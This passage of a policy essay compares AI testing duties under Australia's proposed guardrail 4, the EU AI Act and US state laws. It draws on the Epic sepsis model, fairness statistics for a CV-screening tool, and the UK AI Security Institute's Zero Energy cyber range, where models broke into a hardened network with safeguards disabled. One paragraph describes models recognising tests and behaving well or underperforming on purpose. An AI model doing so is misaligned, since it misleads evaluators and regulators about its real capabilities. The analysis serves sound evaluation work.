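In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the study was retrospective and used records from December 2018 to October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63.

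The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the difference. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis cases, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model learned to predict which sepsis cases clinicians would recognise and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The model raised alerts for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

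Replying in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic suggested that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. It would, but it would also miss more cases, and it would not change the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. A hospital that wants a warning before its staff notice anything needs the kind of test the Michigan team ran.

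One hospital's result might be unusual, and results from later studies varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and got a combined result of 0.65. Almost all of the variation between the pooled results reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how the model would perform at a particular hospital.

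Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital could tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no major differences in performance beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group.

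False alarms remained frequent. When the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a single threshold set by the developer would have performed very differently in the two places. Wong and colleagues recommend that every health system validate the model locally. This supports a testing requirement for deployers as well, which the Australian proposal did not include.

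The model was already in use during the 2026 study, so its alerts may have led staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis. This would inflate the measured accuracy, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the second version arrived. The study also did not measure whether the model saved lives. It appeared about four years after the second version's release. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using that version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

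The EU's testing duties might not have caught the original problem with Epic's sepsis model. Epic had a recognised metric and a great deal of data, and it had reported the model's accuracy. A provider could set a threshold in advance and still use a poor definition of sepsis. The Act requires test data to suit the intended purpose and providers to justify their metrics, but these requirements would help only if an assessor asked how the developer had decided which patients had sepsis.

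### Testing by group

The Melbourne company's test set contains 900 qualified applicants, 800 from group A and 100 from group B. The tool wrongly rejects 80 people from group A, or 10%, and 15 from group B, or 15%. Overall it rejects 95 of the 900, or 10.6%, which is close to group A's rate because most applicants are in group A. The tool passes because the overall rate is below the company's 12% limit and the gap between the groups is at, but not over, its 5-point limit.

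But with only 100 people from group B, luck could have changed the result considerably. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 800 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 100) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured 5 points, so it runs from about −2 to 12 points. The tool may treat group B slightly better than group A, or it may wrongly reject group B more than twice as often. Because the interval includes zero, the company could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference", but that result would be due more to the small size of the test than to how the tool treats the two groups.

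To plan a better test, the company can calculate how many people it needs. Suppose the true rates are 10% and 15%, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, meaning that the 95% interval would exclude zero. With groups of equal size, the number of qualified applicants needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 683

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The same method gives the actual test, with groups of 800 and 100 people, only about a 27% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points.

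Adding more people from group A would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because over 90% of it (measured as variance) comes from group B. If the company kept the groups in their natural proportions of eight to one, it would need about 3,924 qualified applicants, including 436 from group B. Collecting extra CVs from group B until the groups are equal in size would reduce the total to 1,366, but the company would then have to reweight the results to calculate an overall error rate.

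A test on too few people can pass a tool that should fail. Suppose a company tests 20 qualified people from group B and passes the tool if it rejects no more than two of them, or 10%. A tool with a true rejection rate of 15% would pass about 40% of the time. If the company tested 683 people with the same 10% limit, that tool would almost never pass. A rule that passes any tool unless the test proves a problem therefore rewards companies for testing few people.

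The company could reverse this incentive by requiring the whole confidence interval to lie below the limit. The CV tool would then fail, because its interval extends to 12 points and the limit is 5. Even a fair tool would usually fail a small test, so the developer would have to gather enough evidence. A fair tool that rejected 10% of qualified people in both groups would have an 80% chance of passing if the company tested about 566 people from each group. This requirement fits the stricter reading of "probabilistic thresholds" in Article 9, but the article's wording doesn't clearly demand it.

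This approach is hard to apply to small groups because developers may not find enough people to test. If half of the 100 people in group B are women and the tool wrongly rejects 15% of them, the interval for that rate alone runs from about 5% to 25%. Developers may have to pool data from several employers or accept that they can't certify fairness for every subgroup. They can also compare how often the tool selects people from each group, as audits in New York do. This avoids judging who is qualified, but it can't distinguish a biased tool from a difference in the applicants' qualifications.

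### Trying a system in real conditions

Past applications can't show how recruiters will use a shortlist. EU providers may therefore also test a high-risk system on real cases before release, under conditions set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. Guardrail 4 has no comparable procedure. For a trial with the Munich employer, the Melbourne company would have to:

- appoint a legal representative in the EU, as it isn't established there;
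- submit a test plan to the national authority and obtain approval, which in most cases it can assume after 30 days without an answer, if national law permits this;
- register the trial in an EU database;
- sign an agreement with the employer on their respective responsibilities;
- obtain the applicants' informed consent, and let them withdraw at any time without giving a reason;
- have qualified people oversee the trial, and make sure that they can reverse or disregard the tool's recommendations;
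- finish within six months, or within twelve if it notifies the authority and explains why it needs longer.

The authority can inspect the trial without warning. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and fix the problem immediately, or else suspend or end the trial. It also remains liable for any damage.

Two of these conditions are awkward in recruitment. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* says consent must be "freely-given", but someone who needs a job may feel unable to refuse. Those who refuse may also differ from those who agree, which would make the sample less representative. And reversing a rejection does little for the applicant once the employer has filled the job. The safest design is a silent trial, in which recruiters assess every application as usual without seeing the tool's scores, and the company later compares their assessments with the scores. This measures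 the tool's accuracy without affecting anyone's chances, but it can't show whether recruiters would defer to the tool.

If the Munich employer had 500 qualified applicants a month in the same proportions as in the earlier test, and all of them consented, it would take about eight months to reach the 3,924 people needed to detect a 5-point gap. The company would therefore need the extension to the time limit. A smaller employer couldn't supply enough people even in a year, so the company would have to run the trial with several employers at once.

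The original Article 60 covered only the uses listed in Annex III. The July 2026 amendments extended it to many regulated products, and the new *Article 60a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets member states allow similar trials for others. The amended testing rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Providers can therefore run trials well before the high-risk duties take effect.

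### Deciding whether to release

Before release, a system must pass its tests and also meet Article 9's requirement that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes that judgement or by what standard. In practice, the provider has to make it first, and an outside assessor or authority may later disagree.

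The article requires the provider first to remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as that is technically feasible. The provider must then add controls for any remaining risk, where appropriate, and give deployers information and, if necessary, training. For the CV tool, the company would first examine the 15 wrongly rejected people in group B. If many of them had foreign degrees that the model scored too low, it could correct the scoring. As a further control, it could ask recruiters to review applicants just below the cut-off. A warning in the instructions for use would not be enough if the company could have fixed the fault.

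After any such change, the company should test again on applications it has not yet used. Its developers now know which 95 people the tool wrongly rejected and could adjust it until those errors disappeared, without improving it for anyone else. Trying ten versions on the same test set and releasing the one that passes creates a similar problem, because that version may have passed by luck. Article 9 does not mention either practice.

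If the company can't find more applicants from group B, it could delay the release, restrict the tool to uses for which it has enough evidence, or release it with extra human review and accept the uncertainty. Employers would need to know which option it chose and why. Article 15 obliges the company to declare the tool's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but doesn't mention the margin of error, so an employer could read that the gap was 5 points without learning that it could be as large as 12.

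## Testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities

The Melbourne company could plan its tests because it had decided what its CV-screening tool was for. The developer of a large language model can't plan tests in the same way because it can't foresee every task the model will be used for. One customer may use the model to rank job applicants, while others write software with it or ask it about chemistry. The error rate on one of these tasks is little guide to how well the model does the others.

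Developers and legislators therefore ask instead what someone trying to cause harm could do with these models. Testers can investigate this without knowing who the users will be. They choose a harm, such as a cyberattack on a company's network, and try to get the model to carry out the steps that lead to it. The result is relevant to every product that uses the model.

These tests don't replace the ones in the previous section. A model that is useless to hackers may reject too many qualified applicants from one group, so a company that builds a recruitment tool on it must still test the tool.

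### What guardrail 4 asked of developers

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted every developer of a general-purpose model to carry out adversarial testing for dangerous or "emergent" capabilities. Emergent capabilities appear during training although nobody aimed for them. An attachment to the department's paper adds a duty to evaluate the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), its training data and its architecture (the design of the network that uses the weights).

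The department did not explain what these further evaluations should look for. Examining the training data makes sense, since a developer could search it for instructions on making weapons. The weights are much harder to evaluate, because a large model has hundreds of billions of them and researchers can only partly interpret them. A statute that copied the attachment would have needed to specify a method. Otherwise, companies could have met the duty with a few paragraphs of description.

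Guardrail 4 also doesn't specify what should happen if a test finds a dangerous capability. The department came closest under guardrail 2, where it suggested that some risks could be severe enough for an organisation to reconsider deployment. A developer could have tested a model, recorded a dangerous capability and released the model anyway, provided it could defend its risk management.

Cost is another difficulty for small developers. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) report in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that manual adversarial testing takes skilled people and a lot of time, and that testers can be inconsistent and miss kinds of attack. Automated attacks are cheaper and cover more ground, but one study in their review, based on tests of 100 AI products, found that human oversight was still indispensable. A university releasing a small research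 model would have struggled to pay for both.

### Disclosing large training runs

The department added a separate duty under guardrail 9. Any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the Australian government. The department reasoned that a model's underlying capability and the computing power used to train it can be significant predictors of risk. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so disclosure could warn a government well before release.

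As worded, the duty would have been hard to apply. A developer often can't tell whether a model has dangerous emergent capabilities until it has trained and tested the model, and by then a warning about the training run is much less useful. The wording also covered "any organisation", and the department did not settle whether an American company training a model in Texas would have to notify the Australian government. A threshold based on computing power would have solved the first problem, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts.

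This duty was based on an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their adversarial tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, four months after the Australian paper appeared. Guardrail 4 had also relied on the order, because the department expected developers to use testing guidelines that a US standards agency was writing under it.

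A similar EU duty remains in force. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the EU's computing threshold, or of learning that it will.

### Calculating whether a model crosses a threshold

The computing power needed to train a language model is approximately:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token, with about two when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model.

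A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but 36% of California's threshold of 10^26. The same model would reach California's threshold if its developer trained it on about 42 trillion tokens.

The calculation depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each one. If the model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, its training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds. A regulator therefore can't classify a model from its total parameter count alone.

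Training continues after this first stage. California's law counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. The European Commission's guidelines count both, plus the computing power used to generate artificial training data. A developer near a threshold has to add all of this up, and an outsider who knows only the number of parameters and tokens will tend to underestimate the total.

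The Commission generally treats a company that adapts someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, so a fixed threshold misses more and more of the models it was meant to catch. Computing power is still a useful trigger because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

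### How the EU turns test results into a decision

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, although its provider may argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and can change the threshold without a new law.

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are broad, so the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 with a chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show by other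 means that it complies with the Act.

The safety chapter sets out a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

1. The company identifies the risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and humans losing control of the model. It must also look for others, and describe how each risk could lead to harm.
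2. It evaluates the model. Testers must try as hard to bring out a dangerous capability as a realistic attacker would, because a half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is. Independent evaluators must usually take part.
3. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in advance, mainly by what a model can do. It must leave a safety margin for error in the tests and for improvement in the model.
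4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must add protections, restrict the model or hold it back.
5. It reports to the AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model. The report must justify the decision and include samples of what the model did in the tests.

This procedure fills two gaps in guardrail 4. The company has to set its tiers before it sees the results, and reaching a tier has consequences. The main weakness is that each company writes its own tiers, so two companies could get the same result and draw different conclusions. The AI Office can challenge a tier that seems too lenient, but it has no official list of tiers to hold the company to.

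Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" tier for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out this tier. Acting when tests can't rule out a dangerous capability is safer than waiting for proof, since the proof might come from a real attack.

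For the first year in which the duties for general-purpose models applied, the Commission could not fine a company for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to:

- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so;
- require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The postponement of the high-risk duties did not change these dates.

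### California, New York and Australia's new plan

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must each publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime itself, or evading its developer's or user's control.

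When such a company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which matters because staff may use a powerful model for months before the public can.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act drops that ban, closely follows California's law, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

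| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | 10^25, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Testing | The company must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | The company must publish its own method and follow it | The company must publish its own method and follow it |
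| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The state laws mainly require companies to be open about their testing. A company could publish a weak framework, follow it and comply with both laws. Critics could point out the weakness, and the state could penalise the company if it departed from what it had published. That gives companies some reason to be careful, but less than the EU does, because the EU's AI Office can reject a company's assessment. The 400-billion-parameter model would fall outside both state laws, whatever its tests showed.

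Australia's November 2026 plan for frontier AI companies would go further than the state laws in one respect, by making independent evaluation compulsory. According to White, the new regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute, which would provide technical oversight. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* reports that the institute has begun safety testing of frontier systems and works with an international network of similar bodies. Press accounts of the plan do not specify a computing threshold, risk tiers or what would happen after a bad result. Unless the new law specifies the consequences of a bad result, it would repeat the gap in guardrail 4.

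### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published one of the most demanding tests of this kind, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. It used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers can attack without harming anyone, to find out whether a model could discover and exploit a route into a company network by itself.

The institute's earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for models to find. The new one, Zero Energy, had none and followed many of the practices security experts recommend. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute then tested three OpenAI models.

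| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra completed the fastest run in 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

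The AI Security Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the protections that make a model refuse to help with an attack. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) therefore warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. Switching off the safeguards was sensible for measuring capability, because safeguards can fail and anyone who stole the model could remove them. But someone deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how well the safeguards work, which requires a separate test.

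Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The lack of defenders may matter more, because an attack that takes 15 hours gives an alert team time to notice, and the models may not be good at hiding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the newer model was much better at breaking in. Real networks contain mistakes too, but the setup error makes the simulation a less certain test of whether a model can defeat a correctly configured network.

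The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its Critical threshold. The results seem to support that view without proving it. Zero Energy is relevant to the second part of OpenAI's definition, which covers a model attacking well-protected targets when given a general goal, but a single simulated network can't show that a model would find unknown flaws in many real systems.

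OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November after rating it Critical, the company's highest tier. The EU's procedure also allows a company to release such a model if safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. The case for releasing the most capable models therefore depends increasingly on their safeguards, which Zero Energy did not test.

### How long a result stays true

In April 2026 a model completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December two models were beating Zero Energy, a simulation of a hardened network, in every completed run. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said it had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". If a range takes five months to build and a model beats it the first time it is used, testers will often lack a test hard enough for the newest model.

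An easy test can also hide a large improvement. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, but on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so ExploitBench can't show whether a later model is more dangerous.

The assessment of a single model can change within months. In September 2026 Irregular concluded that the capabilities it had observed in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December the AI Security Institute reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network 11 times. The two evaluators used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened", so they could both have been right. But a regulator who had relied on the September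 result would have underestimated the model. It is therefore safer for a law to require state-of-the-art methods, as the EU's does, than to list particular tests. Developers also need to retest models they have already released.

### What success and failure prove

Even a few successful runs are strong evidence that a model can carry out an attack, but a few failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. A model that breaks in on one attempt in ten would fail 12 times in a row about 28% of the time, and its developer could truthfully report that it had never succeeded. An attacker who made 20 attempts with that model would have an 88% chance of getting in at least once, and would spend less than $3,400 if each attempt cost the same as GPT-6.2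 Astra's median run.

If a model fails a dangerous task 29 times in a row, testers can rule out a success rate of 10% or higher with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% or higher takes 299 failures in a row. The result covers only the methods the testers tried, and someone with better tools or more patience might get the model to succeed. The EU's Code of Practice therefore requires a safety margin and a serious effort to bring out what the model can do.

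Tests of safeguards have similar limits. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the model to produce something it should refuse. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the rate can change between sessions, so an auditor who repeats the test may get a different figure. They suggest averaging many sessions. The rate also depends on which attacks the testers chose. One Chinese-language test in Srivastava and colleagues' review exposed serious weaknesses that tests designed around English had missed. A developer could report a low rate because it had tried only easy attacks in one language, so the figure means little without a description of the attacks.

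A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. It might refuse a harmful request because the situation looks like a test, or perform below its real ability. This weakens the evidence from tests in which a model behaved well or failed at something dangerous, which are the results a developer relies on when it argues that a model is safe to release. It doesn't weaken the evidence from the Zero Energy successes, because a model can't break into a network without the ability to do so. More realistic tests reduce the problem, but nobody can yet be sure of having removed it. Assessors should therefore give less weight to good behaviour in a test if the model had clear signs that it was being tested.

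## Monitoring a system after release and retesting it when it changes

The Melbourne company's test results describe one version of its CV-screening tool and one collection of past applications. Either can go out of date if the company retrains the model, the Sydney employer starts advertising different jobs, or applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots.

### What the developer and the deployer must do

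The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted organisations to monitor high-risk systems continuously and to "systematically gather and analyse data" on their behaviour over time. Guardrail 4 was modelled on Article 72 of the EU AI Act but leaves out that article's main instrument, a written monitoring plan. Without one, an Australian company could have waited until problems began to decide what to measure.

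Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring must follow a post-market monitoring plan, which the provider has to write before release because it is part of the technical documentation.

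The Commission was due to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* replaced this with a duty to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for listed uses begin. The EU's legislators wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations, but two companies selling recruitment tools may track different figures, which an authority will struggle to compare. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) argues that reporting should be standardised because loose rules let companies exploit the ambiguity to avoid a new assessment.

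Article 26(5) gives the deployer a smaller role. The Munich employer must monitor the tool according to the instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend use. Guardrail 4 doesn't specify when anyone must stop using a system.

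Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26(5) doesn't list any figures that they must send. If the Munich employer ran the tool on its own servers and reported nothing, the Melbourne company would have little to analyse. The company could ask for the data in its contract. It could also specify in the instructions for use what employers should record each month, since the employer's duty refers to those instructions.

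In practice, the monitoring duty in Article 72 has little to apply to until December 2027, although Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists it as in force since 2 August 2026. The listed date seems formally right, because the postponement covers only three sections of the Act and Article 72 is in none of them. But those sections contain the rules that make a system high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check.

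### What to watch

| What to watch | Example for the CV tool | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The share of CVs in German, missing fields, new kinds of job | A model may cope with new inputs or fail on familiar ones |
| Outputs | Scores and shortlisting rates, overall and by group | Steady totals can hide changes in who gets shortlisted |
| Errors | Unqualified people on the shortlist, CVs that the tool can't read | Recruiters notice errors mainly among the people they see |
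| Complaints | Applicants who ask why they were rejected | Few applicants know that a tool rejected them |
| Human overrides | Recruiters who drop a recommended applicant or rescue a rejected one | A low rate may mean that the tool is good or that nobody checks it |

Overrides are especially hard to interpret. If recruiters overrule the tool in 8% of cases in its first month and 1% a year later, the tool may have improved, or the recruiters may have stopped reading the CVs. The employer can check by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows is wrong. If recruiters accept that recommendation, the low override rate is not evidence that the tool is accurate.

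### Two statistical checks

A control chart is a simple way to monitor outputs. Factories use these charts to tell an ordinary fluctuation from a real change in a process. The tool normally shortlists 25% of the Sydney employer's 2,000 monthly applications. If nothing has changed, the monthly rate will still vary by chance, with a standard error of:

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0097, or 0.97 points

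The usual limits are three standard errors ("three sigma") above and below the normal rate, which gives about 22.1% and 27.9%. The employer would investigate if the tool shortlisted fewer than 442 people in a month or more than 558.

The monthly rate would cross these limits by chance alone about once in 370 months, or 31 years. Limits wide enough to make false alarms this rare also make the chart slow to detect a real change. If the true rate fell to 23%, the chart would have about a 17% chance of raising an alarm each month, so the employer would wait six months on average for one. By then the tool would have shortlisted about 240 fewer people than at the earlier rate.

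Limits at two standard errors would catch the same fall in its first month about half the time, but would also give a false alarm roughly every 22 months. That trade-off seems better for a single employer. A developer that monitors 200 such employers would get about nine false alarms a month and might reasonably prefer the wider limits.

The chart also depends on the number of applications. An employer that receives 20 a month would have a lower limit below zero, so the tool could reject every applicant without triggering an alarm.

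An overall rate can also stay constant while the rates for different groups diverge. Suppose that 1,600 of Sydney's monthly applicants come from group A and 400 from group B, and that the tool at first shortlists 25% of each. Later it shortlists 440 people from group A (27.5%) and 60 from group B (15%), so the total is still 500. A separate chart for group B, with limits of about 18.5% and 31.5%, would show the change at once, but a chart for group A would not, because 27.5% is within its limits.

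The second check looks at the scores behind the decisions. Lenders have long used the population stability index (PSI) to find out whether the people they score today resemble those they scored before. The employer divides the scores into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band with the share at release:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

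Suppose the bands each held 25% of applicants at release, and the shares from lowest to highest are now 15%, 25%, 25% and 35%. The two middle bands contribute nothing. The result is:

(0.15 − 0.25) × ln(0.15 / 0.25) + (0.35 − 0.25) × ln(0.35 / 0.25) ≈ 0.051 + 0.034 = 0.085

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 moderate change, and anything higher large change. The employer would therefore do nothing, although the bottom band has 200 fewer applicants and the top band 200 more. With 2,000 applicants, chance alone would normally produce a PSI well under 0.01. With 20 applicants, the PSI would exceed 0.1 by chance more than half the time. The conventional thresholds do not depend on the number of people scored, so a developer should set its own according to that number.

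The control chart would detect this shift if the tool shortlists everyone in the original top band, because the rate would rise from 25% to 35%. If the tool always shortlists the best 25%, the rate can't change and neither check would detect the shift.

The PSI can also detect a change that the chart misses. If the shares moved to 40%, 15%, 20% and 25%, the top band and the shortlisting rate would stay the same, but the PSI would be about 0.13. The company should then find out what lowered the scores of many rejected applicants.

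Both checks compare the present with the past, so neither can find an error that was there at release. They would also miss an update that changed which people received high scores but not how many.

### Errors that nobody sees

To know whether the tool is rejecting the right people, the company needs to know how well applicants would do the job. Recruiters can assess a shortlisted applicant within days, but an employer may need a year to learn whether a new employee is good at the job, and it never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Of the metrics used before release, the employer can therefore still measure precision but not recall.

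Other uses have similar problems. A bank doesn't find out whether someone it refused would have repaid the loan. In a hospital, staff who act on an alert can prevent the outcome it predicted, so a useful warning may look like a false alarm.

Retraining the tool only on people whom employers interviewed or hired can make such errors permanent.

The most practical remedy is for people to review a random sample of rejections. The tool rejects about 1,500 applicants a month in Sydney. Recruiters could reread 300 of those applicants' CVs in ten hours, at two minutes each. They shouldn't see the tool's scores, and the sample should include some shortlisted CVs so that they can't assume the tool rejected everyone in it.

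Suppose they judge that 12 of the 300 rejected applicants, or 4%, were qualified. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 6%, so the tool is probably turning away between 30 and 90 qualified people a month. In the pre-release test, 3.8% of its rejections (95 of 2,525) were wrong, so this result would not suggest that the tool had got worse. If the rate doubled to 8%, a control chart for these reviews would have about a 60% chance of raising an alarm in the first month.

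A sample this size provides little information about small groups. If a fifth of the rejected applicants belong to group B, the sample will include only about 60 of them. The employer can review more people from group B and reweight the overall result, as in the pre-release test.

Reviewers can also share the tool's faults. If both undervalue foreign degrees, the review will miss the problem. A stronger check is to interview a few randomly chosen rejected applicants each month without telling the interviewers how those applicants were chosen. This costs more, but it gives some applicants a second chance and produces evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a CV.

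Neither guardrail 4 nor Article 72 mentions reviewing rejected cases. A provider could present a monitoring plan with many output charts and still have no way to find the tool's most serious errors. The Commission's template would be most useful if it included a question about how providers will find errors that nobody reports.

### When an updated system becomes a new one

Monitoring may show that the tool needs an update, and the original assessment may not cover the updated version. Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that was unforeseen in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The law treats a system modified in this way as a new system, which needs a new conformity assessment.

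A company that changes a product can keep its existing tests and documents for anything the change didn't affect, according to the EU's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product rules.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through a case close to the Melbourne company's. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. It later uses the system to choose employees for promotion, adds data on their performance and attendance, and installs a feature that analyses video recordings. Unless the first assessment anticipated all this, it is likely to be a substantial modification. Schnurr then describes four smaller changes that are harder to classify:

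- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies.
- It periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly alter results for different demographic groups.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through settings that the vendor provides.
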